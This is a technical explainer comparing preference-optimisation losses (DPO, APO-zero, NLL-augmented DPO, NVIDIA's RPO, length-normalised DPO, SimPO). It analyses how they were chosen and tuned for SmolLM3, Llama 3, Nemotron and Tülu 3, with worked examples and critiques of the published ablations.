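Zephyr 141B clearly led the three models on exact instruction following and reasoning, but had the lowest MT-Bench score. However, the three have different base models, and Hugging Face described early evaluations of the new Mixtral-8x22B base as extremely strong. Without an SFT or DPO run on the same base, the scores are not enough to separate the effect of ORPO from the quality of the base model. They do show that one training stage on a few thousand pairs can turn a base model of this size into a capable assistant.

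### The return to DPO, and APO-zero

For SmolLM2, a family of small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, Hugging Face went back to SFT followed by DPO. Its *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on the development of the next model, SmolLM3, says DPO is widely popular because it is simple to implement, stable in practice and effective with modest amounts of data.

For SmolLM3 the team changed the loss again, to APO-zero, one of two forms of anchored preference optimisation. It addresses the fact that DPO rewards only the gap between two answers. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes that DPO usually widens the gap by making the rejected answer less probable rather than by making the chosen one more probable. APO-zero treats each answer separately:

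loss = [1 − σ(β · h(chosen))] + σ(β · h(rejected))

At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is 1. It falls if the chosen answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model, or if the rejected one becomes less probable. The loss equals the sum of KTO's two losses for a pair if z₀ is zero and the weights are equal.

In Zephyr-7B's training log, the final average log-ratios are −45 for chosen answers and −83 for rejected ones. For a pair with those values and β at 0.1, the DPO loss is about 0.02, close to its minimum of zero. The APO-zero loss is about 0.99, barely below its starting value of 1, because the fall in the chosen answer's probability cancels nearly all the benefit of lowering the rejected answer's. APO-zero's pull on each answer is also strongest at the start and weakens as the answer's probability moves away from its reference value in either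 direction.

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer, so in its documentation Hugging Face recommends it when the chosen answers are better than the model's own. When the model's answers are already better, Hugging Face suggests APO-down, which lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers but lowers the rejected one's more.

### Choosing a loss for SmolLM3

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or, in its extended thinking mode, write out a long chain of reasoning first. Preference tuning had to improve both modes. For direct answers, Hugging Face used pairs from the instruction-following part of the Tülu 3 preference data. No preference data with written-out reasoning existed at the time, so for the thinking mode the team used the same prompts and paired Qwen3-32B's answers with those of the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B.

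The team then trained for one epoch with each of several losses. IFEval was the in-domain test, and the out-of-domain tests included AIME25, a set of problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Hugging Face reports that APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT checkpoint. It also had the best overall out-of-domain results, so the team chose it for all further experiments. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the model's announcement, adds that APO had scored higher than DPO in internal tests and describes APO's objective as more stable.

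The gain of 15 to 20 points is APO-zero's improvement over the SFT checkpoint, not over DPO. It therefore includes everything the model learned from the new pairs, which the Tülu 3 developers had designed for the same kind of constraint that IFEval checks. Any reasonable preference loss would probably have improved the score a good deal with those pairs. The out-of-domain results are more relevant to the choice of loss, since the training data gave no loss an obvious advantage there.

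Small differences between losses on AIME25 could easily be due to chance. The test has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points on a single attempt. Without extended thinking, even the finished SmolLM3 solved only 9.3%, fewer than three problems on average. The benchmarks were also no longer held-out once the team had used them to choose the loss.

### The sweeps of learning rate, β and dataset size

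After choosing APO-zero, the team varied its main settings, starting from a checkpoint trained on the complete SFT dataset. It tried learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, or 1/200 to 1/2 of the SFT rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Rates of about a tenth of the SFT rate improved performance both with and without extended thinking, but higher rates made performance with extended thinking worse. Without extended thinking, 5 × 10⁻⁶ was best, mostly because of results on the coding test LiveCodeBench. The team settled on 10⁻⁶ and recommends searching between a fifth and a twentieth of the SFT rate.

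Hugging Face says this confirms a rule learned from Zephyr-7B, that preference tuning works best at about a tenth of the SFT learning rate. But Zephyr's DPO rate was a fortieth of its SFT rate, and Tunstall and Beeching had advised about a hundredth. The APO paper used 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the rate chosen for SmolLM3. This variation fits Mahadik and colleagues' finding that good settings do not transfer reliably.

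The team tried β values from 0.01 to 0.99. A value of 0.1 gave the best scores both with and without extended thinking, though the scores without it varied little. Lower values left the model worse than the SFT checkpoint.

The playbook's explanation of this result reverses the direction of β. It associates low values with staying close to the reference model and high values with fitting the preference data. Under the standard definition, a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference, and this is also true of APO-zero. APO-zero's training signal for an answer drops to about a fifth of its initial strength once β times the log-ratio reaches 3, which happens at a log-ratio of 30 if β is 0.1 and at 300 if β is 0.01.

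The mistake reverses the lesson. Hugging Face concludes that matching the preference data helps more than staying close to the reference model, and warns that high values of β may erase abilities the model had after SFT. The sweep instead suggests that the model got worse when a low β let it move too far from the SFT checkpoint, so low values are the ones that risk erasing abilities. The advice to search between 0.01 and 0.5 still holds, but a developer whose model is forgetting things should raise β, not lower it as the playbook's explanation implies.

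Performance was broadly stable across datasets of 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, and even small datasets improved on the SFT checkpoint. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues) likewise found, in tests on 13 benchmarks, that preference methods often came close to their best results with only part of the training data. In SmolLM3's thinking mode, scores fell somewhat when the dataset exceeded 100,000 pairs. The final run used 169,000, which may have been too many for that mode. Hugging Face plans to use smaller datasets when it needs to try many ideas quickly, which would also reduce the compute needed to compare losses with several random seeds.

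### Losing and recovering long-context ability

After preference tuning, SmolLM3 was better at mathematics, science, coding, chat, instruction following and multilingual tasks, but worse at handling long inputs. Its score fell on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. A chat benchmark would not have shown this decline or Tülu 2's decline on TydiQA.

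Hugging Face traced the problem mainly to a stage before SFT, in which the model trained on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text. The preference data may have added to it, because they contained no examples longer than 24,000 tokens, while the model was supposed to handle up to 128,000. The team did not publish a run with longer preference pairs, so we don't know how much of the damage came from preference tuning. Nothing suggests that APO-zero did more damage than DPO would have.

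The team repaired the model by merging checkpoints, which means averaging their weights, rather than retraining it. It first averaged the APO checkpoints. It then combined the result with a checkpoint from before SFT that still handled long inputs well, giving the APO average a weight of 0.9 and the older checkpoint 0.1. The merged model recovered the base model's RULER score at lengths up to 128,000 tokens and kept its performance on other tasks. Hugging Face released this merged model, so SmolLM3's published scores do not measure the direct output of APO-zero training.

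### How far the SmolLM3 result reaches

The evidence for including a preference stage is stronger than the evidence for APO-zero. Preference training improved SmolLM3 over its SFT checkpoint in both modes and across a wide range of dataset sizes. The choice of loss rests on a single comparison, which the team ran before it searched for good settings. Its later sweeps covered only APO-zero, so it did not tune DPO or the other candidates in the same way. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned each loss separately, found no alternative that clearly beat DPO.

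The data also suited APO-zero, which Hugging Face recommends when the chosen answers are better than what the model can write itself. That was probably true in the thinking mode, where the chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B, a model more than ten times the size of SmolLM3. On pairs made from SmolLM3's own answers, raising the probability of the chosen one would teach it less, and the ranking of the objectives could change. A larger model already as good as Qwen3-32B might do better with APO-down.

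APO-zero was a sensible choice for SmolLM3. The team needed a loss that worked on its own model and data, and found one through experiments that took little effort. It had no time for reinforcement learning before the release. Hugging Face advises other developers to compare several losses on their own reasoning data. The January 2024 results support this advice, since changing the model was enough to change the ranking of the losses.

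## Why did Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 change the DPO loss?

In mid-2024, NVIDIA and Meta published the recipes for Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3. Both companies used DPO and added a loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, because DPO alone can make that answer less likely. Meta also left some tokens out of the DPO loss, and NVIDIA followed DPO with a new objective that accounts for how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. Neither company published an ablation of these changes at the time, so the best evidence about them comes from later work.

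### How the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less probable. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected answer −120, and training moves them to −110 and −150. The log-ratios are then −10 and −30, the gap is 20, and a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 2. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, but the chosen answer is now e^10 (about 22,000) times less probable.

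DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, even though its gradient pushes that answer's log-probability up as hard as it pushes the rejected answer's down. The same weights produce both answers, so if the two have much in common, an update that lowers one tends to lower the other. In Zephyr-7B, for example, both became less likely.

The fall may be harmless, because any particular wording of a long answer is very improbable to begin with, and the lost probability may go to other wordings that are just as good. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents worse cases, where the probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning. In experiments that trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, this made the model less safe. The damage came mainly from pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations in the model, and filtering out those pairs could prevent it.

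### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of SFT and DPO, each with newly collected data. Human annotators talked to the latest models and, at each turn, compared answers from two of them. They graded the difference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels. Some annotators also edited the chosen answer into a third, better one. About 82% of the comparisons were general English conversation, with the rest split fairly evenly between code, other languages, and reasoning and tool use.

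Meta first trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It then sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best available chat model and used the reward model to pick one for the SFT data. After SFT, Meta ran DPO, mostly on the newest comparisons. The answers in those comparisons came from the best models of the previous rounds, so they resembled the output of the model being trained. Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

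For DPO, Meta used a β of 0.1, as in Zephyr, but a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which was 20 times Zephyr's and equal to the rate Meta used for SFT on its largest models. Hugging Face's rule of thumb would have given a tenth of that. Such a high rate may be one reason Meta needed to stabilise the training.

### Masked tokens and the NLL term

Llama 3's chat format uses header tokens to introduce each message and termination tokens to end it. Meta found that including these tokens in the DPO loss could make the model repeat the end of its answer or stop abruptly, so it masked them out for both answers in a pair. Meta's hypothesis is that the faults arise because both answers contain these tokens, so DPO has to make the same token more likely in one answer and less likely in the other. This is plausible, since a model that produced termination tokens at the wrong time would show both faults.

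Meta's other change was the NLL term:

loss = DPO loss + 0.2 · NLL(chosen)

Meta said the NLL term helped to preserve the format of the answers and to keep the chosen answer's log-probability from falling, and cited two earlier papers. How strongly it does so depends on whether the NLL is summed or averaged over the answer's tokens, which Meta did not specify. In the example above, the DPO loss fell by 0.566 while the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 10 nats. With a sum, the NLL term would add 2.0 to the loss, far more than the DPO loss fell, and so would discourage the change. With an average over 284 tokens, the mean answer length in Meta's preference data, it would add only 0.007. A developer who copies the weight of 0.2 without knowing which version Meta used could therefore get a very different loss.

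Meta published no scores comparing training with and without either change. It reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, but it published neither results nor settings for its PPO runs. Ivison and colleagues had found a small advantage for PPO on UltraFeedback. Meta's account is useful as a report of what worked at very large scale, but outsiders cannot tell how well it tuned PPO. In Llama 4, Meta made DPO a smaller stage of post-training.

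Meta also reported, again without figures, that DPO on short texts did not harm Llama 3's ability to handle long ones, provided that the SFT checkpoint was already good at this. By contrast, SFT on only short examples caused significant regressions, and Meta found the best balance by making 0.1% of the SFT data long. It suspected that DPO did less damage because it took fewer steps than SFT. NVIDIA was more cautious with a later model, *Nemotron-H* (2025), extending some preference examples to as many as 32,000 tokens to help retain long-context ability.

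### NVIDIA's imitation loss

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the chosen and rejected answers in NVIDIA's DPO training runs both became steadily less likely as the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answers were good. Long training also led to overfitting, and a better score on one test, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a worse score on another, such as MMLU.

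NVIDIA responded by adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers, the same idea as Meta's NLL term. It thought this especially important because several intermediate models, rather than the model being trained, had written the answers in its preference data. NVIDIA ranked most of these answers with its own reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. For mathematics problems with known solutions, and for instructions that a program could check, it judged answers by correctness instead.

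With an imitation loss, the model also learns the faults of the answers it imitates. So where NVIDIA had no correct solution to check against, it used the reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen answers. This left 160,000 pairs, and NVIDIA trained on them for one epoch.

NVIDIA searched for an SFT weight between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, far below Meta's 0.2, but its β was also very small, between 0.0003 and 0.003. With a β of 0.001, the gap of 20 in the worked example gives a margin of only 0.02 and a loss of 0.683, just below the starting value of 0.693. DPO would therefore keep widening the gap well past the point where it would have slowed with a β of 0.1. This weak constraint to stay close to the reference model may have contributed to the falling likelihoods, although NVIDIA did not test this.

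### Fitting the size of the reward gap

NVIDIA blamed part of the overfitting on the fact that DPO ignores how much better the chosen answer is. Some rejected answers in its data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and DPO made the model unlearn them anyway. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) instead gives each pair a target based on the reward model's scores. Write h for an answer's log-ratio, as before, and r for its score from the reward model:

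a = β · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

b = η · [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]

loss = σ(b) · log[σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) · log[(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))]

Here a is the ordinary DPO margin, and b is the reward gap multiplied by a scale η, which NVIDIA set to 1. Applying σ to each gives a probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities, so it is zero when a equals b and grows as a rises above or falls below b.

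In the worked example, training raised the margin to 2. If the reward gap is also 2, the RPO loss is zero and this pair needs no further training. If the reward gap is only 0.5, the chosen answer has about a 62% chance of winning under the reward model, and a margin of 2 is too large. The RPO loss is then 0.219, up from 0.030 at the start, and further training would narrow the margin. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO is the special case in which every reward gap is infinite. IPO also sets a finite target for the margin, but it uses the same target for every pair.

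Meta trained its Llama 2 reward model with a margin term in the loss, but dropped the term for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew. Meta used the annotators' grades to decide which pairs to keep, while NVIDIA put the size of the difference between the two responses into the loss.

The chosen answer can still become less likely under RPO, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −10 and −30 give the same loss as +10 and −10. NVIDIA therefore kept the SFT loss during RPO, at a weight of 10⁻⁵.

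### What each stage added

NVIDIA ran RPO three times after DPO. Each time, the checkpoint from the previous run served as both the starting point and the reference model. The scores after each stage were as follows:

| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, 1–10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
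| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (exact instructions, per prompt) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO hardly changed the scores, while the first run of RPO improved every score and raised IFEval by 16.5 points. The change of loss may not explain all of this difference, because the two stages also differed in other ways. The RPO stage used 300,000 pairs instead of 160,000 and filtered the chosen answers less strictly. NVIDIA also tried values of β up to 1 for RPO, more than 300 times the highest value it had tried for DPO. Finally, RPO started from a model already trained with DPO.

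The preference data included prompts from the GSM8K training set and instructions whose responses a program could check, so the two tests with the clearest gains also resembled the training data. NVIDIA did not say how much of this data went into each stage. It also published no results from a second round of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs, which would have shown whether the new loss mattered.

The later iterations did not improve the model on every test, so they only partly support NVIDIA's remark that it kept improving. The third run lowered the MT-Bench score and left IFEval unchanged. HumanEval fell by 2.4 points in the second run and rose by 4.9 in the third, a gain of only about eight of its 164 problems.

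### Controlled comparisons of RPO and DPO

Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, later made the missing comparison in a simplified setting. They started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several answers from the models' own SFT checkpoints. They used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to judge both the training pairs and the final test, so the test measures exactly the preference that the training data express. The table gives win rates against the SFT checkpoint on the AlpacaEval prompts, with settings tuned for each method.

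| Method | 8B (% wins) | 70B (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| RPO | 72.8 | 80.9 |
| Online RPO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 85.5 |

Offline RPO was no better than DPO. The difference at 8 billion parameters was within the margin of error, and DPO was slightly ahead in the single run at 70 billion. Online RPO beat both, but its advantage depended on direct access to the judge. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained only on the preference pairs, online RPO at 70 billion parameters won just 52.2% of comparisons.

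Repeating the training, with fresh answers from the latest model each time, also improved results both online and offline. This suggests that repeated training and the larger dataset could explain much of Nemotron-4's improvement, even without the change to the loss. The test is incomplete because Sun and colleagues did not measure mathematics, code or exact instruction following. Their pairs also came from the model being trained, whereas Nemotron-4's did not.

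*Nemotron-H* supports the same conclusion on ordinary benchmarks. NVIDIA trained two experimental 8-billion-parameter models, a standard Transformer and a hybrid architecture, on 200,000 pairs with several rounds of either RPO or DPO. It found only marginal differences between the objectives. The best Transformer came from three rounds of RPO and the best hybrid model from two rounds of DPO. NVIDIA did not publish the other candidates' scores, so readers cannot verify the size of the differences.

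### What happened to RPO

NVIDIA still chose RPO for the released Nemotron-H-8B-Instruct. It trained the model first on general prompts, then on exact instructions of the kind found in IFEval, and finally on pairs of the model's own answers. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a family of reasoning models released a month later, the smallest of which had two rounds of offline RPO on its own answers. Its IFEval score rose from 69.9 to 79.3 with reasoning on and to 82.1 with it off. The second round targeted instruction following, and the other scores moved much less. On half of the AIME25 mathematics problems, accuracy with reasoning on fell from 51.6% to 47.1%, a drop of less than one problem out of 15.

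NVIDIA trained the larger Llama-Nemotron Super with online RPO, and two iterations raised its Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. Its scores on NVIDIA's other tests also improved, except on IFEval. For the largest model, NVIDIA used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

NVIDIA later replaced RPO with other methods. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), it used DPO followed by GRPO and further reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describe RLVR followed by RLHF, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes RLVR followed by training on token-by-token feedback from more than ten specialised teacher models. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one of the teacher models learned chat mainly through RLHF.

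Nemotron 3 Nano still uses the size of the quality gap between answers, but without the RPO loss. Its reward model scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and rates how far apart two answers are in quality. GRPO then trains the model on the resulting rewards.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that handles images, audio and video as well as text, still used offline preference tuning. NVIDIA combined DPO with a loss that classifies each answer separately as correct or incorrect. Like the NLL term, this loss makes training depend on more than the gap between two answers.

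### Does protecting the chosen answer protect the model?

The NLL term rests on the assumption that keeping the chosen answers likely also prevents wider damage. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, examined this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with length-normalised DPO and an NLL term with a weight of 0.5. Yuan calls this combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO), but unlike NVIDIA's RPO, it does not use reward gaps.

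The 549 training pairs were about company financial filings. In about two-thirds of them, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected one a shortened version with numbers, dates and references removed. In the rest, both answers were calls to a software tool, and the rejected one named the wrong tool. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested three tasks with 160 questions each.

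| Task | Before | After | Change in the correct answer's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Assign a query to one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

On the training pairs, the NLL term appeared to work as intended. The chosen answers ended about as likely as under the reference model, while the rejected answers became more than a million times less likely per token. But accuracy on the category task fell by 30 percentage points, and the drop was large for every seed. In some errors, the model invented a category, such as a label made from the words of a question about quarterly revenue. These errors were most common partway through training and then declined, while wrong choices among the five real categories kept increasing.

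The category task had no examples in the preference data, and its answers were single labels, whereas the preference pairs favoured long analyses. Fact extraction had no examples either, but its performance hardly dropped, so missing data alone cannot explain the category task's decline. Yuan suggests that the difference in format matters, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

A strict text comparison also understated the model's accuracy on fact extraction. Midway through training, it put accuracy at 61.6%, because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". After Yuan corrected for such differences, accuracy was 98.8%.

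Yuan ran no version without the NLL term, so the experiment cannot show whether the term reduced the damage, had no effect or made it worse. Yuan also trained only 0.034% of the model's parameters, on pairs that were easy to tell apart. The experiment does establish that stable probabilities for the chosen answers are not enough to show that a model has kept its other abilities. Meta and NVIDIA were right that DPO can make good answers less likely, but a developer who adds an NLL term still needs to test tasks that the preference data do not cover.

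## Why did Tülu 3 choose length-normalised DPO?

Lambert and colleagues chose length-normalised DPO for Tülu 3 because it was the only method that improved on their SFT checkpoint in a comparison of eleven training runs on an early version of the model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation, because the winning run also trained for a third as long as the only run with standard DPO. Later pipelines have copied both the loss and its β of 5 but have published little new evidence for either.

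### Dividing by length

Write |y| for the number of tokens in an answer and, as before, h(y) for its log-ratio. For comparison, the standard DPO loss is:

loss = −log σ(β · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)])

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of its own answer:

loss = −log σ(β · [h(chosen) / |chosen| − h(rejected) / |rejected|])

SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024), also divides by length, but it drops the reference model and adds a target margin γ:

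loss = −log σ(β · [log π(chosen) / |chosen| − log π(rejected) / |rejected|] − γ)

SimPO therefore scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues justify this by arguing that a model generating text roughly favours answers with a high average log-probability, whereas DPO trains on how much an answer's log-probability has changed relative to a reference model. They found that after DPO training on UltraFeedback, the model still gave the rejected answer the higher average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that the DPO score ranked correctly.

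Length-normalised DPO lies between DPO and SimPO. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that it equals SimPO with a margin that varies from pair to pair. The margin is larger when the reference model assigns the chosen answer a higher per-token probability than the rejected one, and smaller when the reverse is true. They suggest that this could make the loss less sensitive to wrong labels.

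### How length distorts the margin

Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of +8, while the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of +2. Both answers have become more probable by the same amount per token, 0.02, so the model has not learned to favour either answer's style or content. With β at 0.1, standard DPO still computes a margin of 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 0.6, and its loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437. The normalised margin is zero, so the loss stays at 0.693 and the pair keeps its full weight in the next update.

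Swapping the labels, so that the short answer is the chosen one, changes the standard margin to −0.6 and raises the loss to 1.037, although the per-token changes are still equal. The same shift therefore lowers the standard DPO loss when the better answer is long and raises it when the better answer is short. In a dataset where the chosen answers tend to be longer, a model can lower the loss partly by making long answers more probable.

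Length also affects the size of the updates. In standard DPO, every token in a pair has the same weight, so a 400-token answer can contribute about four times as much to the gradient as a 100-token answer. Normalisation gives each token in the longer answer a quarter of the weight of a token in the shorter one.

In DPO's derivation, the term β · log Z(x) cancels between the two answers. Dividing by length turns it into β · log Z(x) / |y|, which cancels only if the answers are equally long. Length-normalised DPO is therefore a practical adjustment rather than an exact rewriting of the original reinforcement-learning problem.

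### Why β is 5 and not 0.1

A β of 5 in the normalised loss is not directly comparable to Zephyr's 0.1 in the standard loss, because the normalised loss divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. If both answers have the same length, this has the same effect as dividing β by that length. For 250-token answers, a β of 5 therefore acts like 5 / 250 = 0.02 in the standard loss, and matching Zephyr's 0.1 would take a β of 25. This comparison follows from the two formulas, but Lambert and colleagues do not make it.

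On such answers, Tülu 3's setting penalises drift from the reference model about a fifth as strongly as Zephyr's did. This ratio depends on answer length, because a β of 5 acts like 0.05 on 100-token answers and like 0.005 on 1,000-token answers. The conversion also fits Grinsztajn and colleagues' finding that averaging over tokens needs a much higher β than summing.

### The eleven runs

Lambert and colleagues trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with four methods. For PPO, they first trained reward models on the same dataset and reused its prompts. The table gives every run they report, with its settings and average score.

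| Method | Learning rate | β | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO (γ/β = 0.5) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO (γ/β = 0.3) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |
| Normalised DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
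| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

Only two runs beat the SFT checkpoint, and both used length-normalised DPO. Lambert and colleagues concluded that this loss worked best and tuned it further. They also expected it to counteract the judges' bias towards long answers. They credit the original DPO paper with proposing the variant and Meng and colleagues with finding settings that made it work.

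### Training length changed along with the loss

The winning run trained length-normalised DPO for one epoch, while the standard DPO run used three. With the same β, learning rate and batch size as the winner, normalised DPO scored 53.4 after three epochs, 1.8 points below standard DPO. Cutting training to one epoch raised its score by 3.9 points. The table has no one-epoch run of standard DPO, which would have finished first if the same cut had raised its score by a little over two points.

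A shorter run might have helped standard DPO, because Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three epochs in preliminary experiments and found that one generally worked best for every method they compared, including standard DPO. The standard run in the Tülu 3 table instead took its β, learning rate, batch size and three epochs from the Zephyr and Tülu 2 recipe. This was a natural baseline because the team had used it before, but it was a year old, and Lambert and colleagues tried only those settings for standard DPO, while they made six attempts with normalised DPO.

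Four of those six attempts differ from the standard run only in the loss and β. Their scores rise steadily with β, from 46.8 at 2 to 55.7 at 15. Standard DPO scores 55.2, which beats two of them, ties with one and falls half a point short of the run with a β of 15. That run is also the closest to the standard run in strictness, because a β of 15 acts like 0.1 on 150-token answers. So in the fairest comparison available, normalisation adds about half a point.

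The rest of the pattern suggests that the early recipe trained too hard. Raising β, lowering the learning rate and stopping after one epoch all keep the model closer to its SFT checkpoint, and each improved normalised DPO's score. β also multiplies the gradient, and according to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, a very small β can leave the gradients so weak that the model hardly moves away from the reference. That did not happen here, since a model that had hardly moved would have scored close to 55.7, and the run with a β of 2 ended almost nine points lower.

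Chance probably does not explain length-normalised DPO's lead, though it could explain a difference of half a point. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage of the 8-billion-parameter model with five random seeds, the average scores stayed between 59.8 and 60.1. But preference tuning may be less stable than SFT, as Li's repeated DPO runs suggest, and each row in the table is a single run.

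SimPO was run only twice, but both runs used pairs of β and γ that Meng and colleagues had published for Llama 3 models, with a learning rate close to theirs or half of it. The batch size was four times that of the DPO runs, so the SimPO runs made only about 500 updates, compared with about 2,000 for the winning run. Too few updates would explain a small gain, but would not explain a loss of three or four points.

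### The settings Tülu 3 used

For the final models, Lambert and colleagues kept the normalised loss, the β of 5 and the single epoch. They raised the batch size from 32 to 128, but the final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model was about four times as large as UltraFeedback, so the number of updates stayed at about 2,000. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for that model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70-billion-parameter one. Training took 10 hours on 8 H100 GPUs for the smaller model and 19 hours on 64 for the larger.

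Tuning the larger model showed that its score was sensitive to the learning rate. On the final data mix, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ scored 74.35 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 71.14. This 3.2-point difference is larger than the 2.1-point gap between the best normalised run and standard DPO in the original comparison. On an earlier mix, the higher rate did better, scoring 72.74 against 71.17 for the lower one.

Lambert and colleagues chose length-normalised DPO early and used it to run their many data ablations, which helped them decide which preference pairs to keep. They explain that it was simpler and faster than alternatives such as PPO. This made sense for a team that needed to train many models. Because the team used this loss to select the final Tülu 3 data, the data suit it, and a later comparison of losses on those data might favour it. The team returned to PPO in a separate experiment later in development,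 but not to standard DPO or SimPO.

### SimPO's gains in chat and losses in mathematics

Tülu 3's poor SimPO scores are hard to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' paper, in which SimPO clearly beat DPO. They tested both methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two set-ups. In the first, they took a base model through SFT and then trained it on UltraFeedback, as the Zephyr developers had done. In the second, they started from the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the two models and had those write new answers to the UltraFeedback prompts. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Each cell below gives the scores of the starting checkpoint, DPO and SimPO, in that order. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

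| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 (% wins) | Arena-Hard (% wins) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 8.4 / 15.1 / 21.5 | 1.3 / 10.4 / 16.6 | 28.1 / 21.8 / 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 / 26.8 / 32.1 | 12.6 / 16.3 / 21.0 | 40.5 / 40.3 / 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 6.2 / 18.2 / 22.0 | 3.3 / 15.9 / 23.4 | 46.3 / 38.7 / 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 / 40.3 / 44.7 | 22.3 / 32.6 / 33.8 | 68.7 / 49.8 / 50.7 |

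SimPO scored highest on both chat benchmarks in all four cases. Its GSM8K score was always below the starting checkpoint's, and in two cases well below DPO's. Its scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge, stayed within about 1.5 points of the starting checkpoint's. SimPO's and DPO's averages over six academic tests never differed by more than 0.6 points.

The third row is the closest to Tülu 3's experiment, since it uses a Llama 3 base model, the original UltraFeedback answers and almost the same settings. In that row, SimPO lost 15 points on GSM8K and gained 16 on AlpacaEval 2. Tülu 3's development suite has two mathematics tests and only one chat benchmark among its twelve scores, so an objective that improves chat but weakens mathematics will tend to do badly on its average. The two papers' different conclusions about SimPO may therefore be due more to their choice of benchmarks than to differences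 in how SimPO performed.

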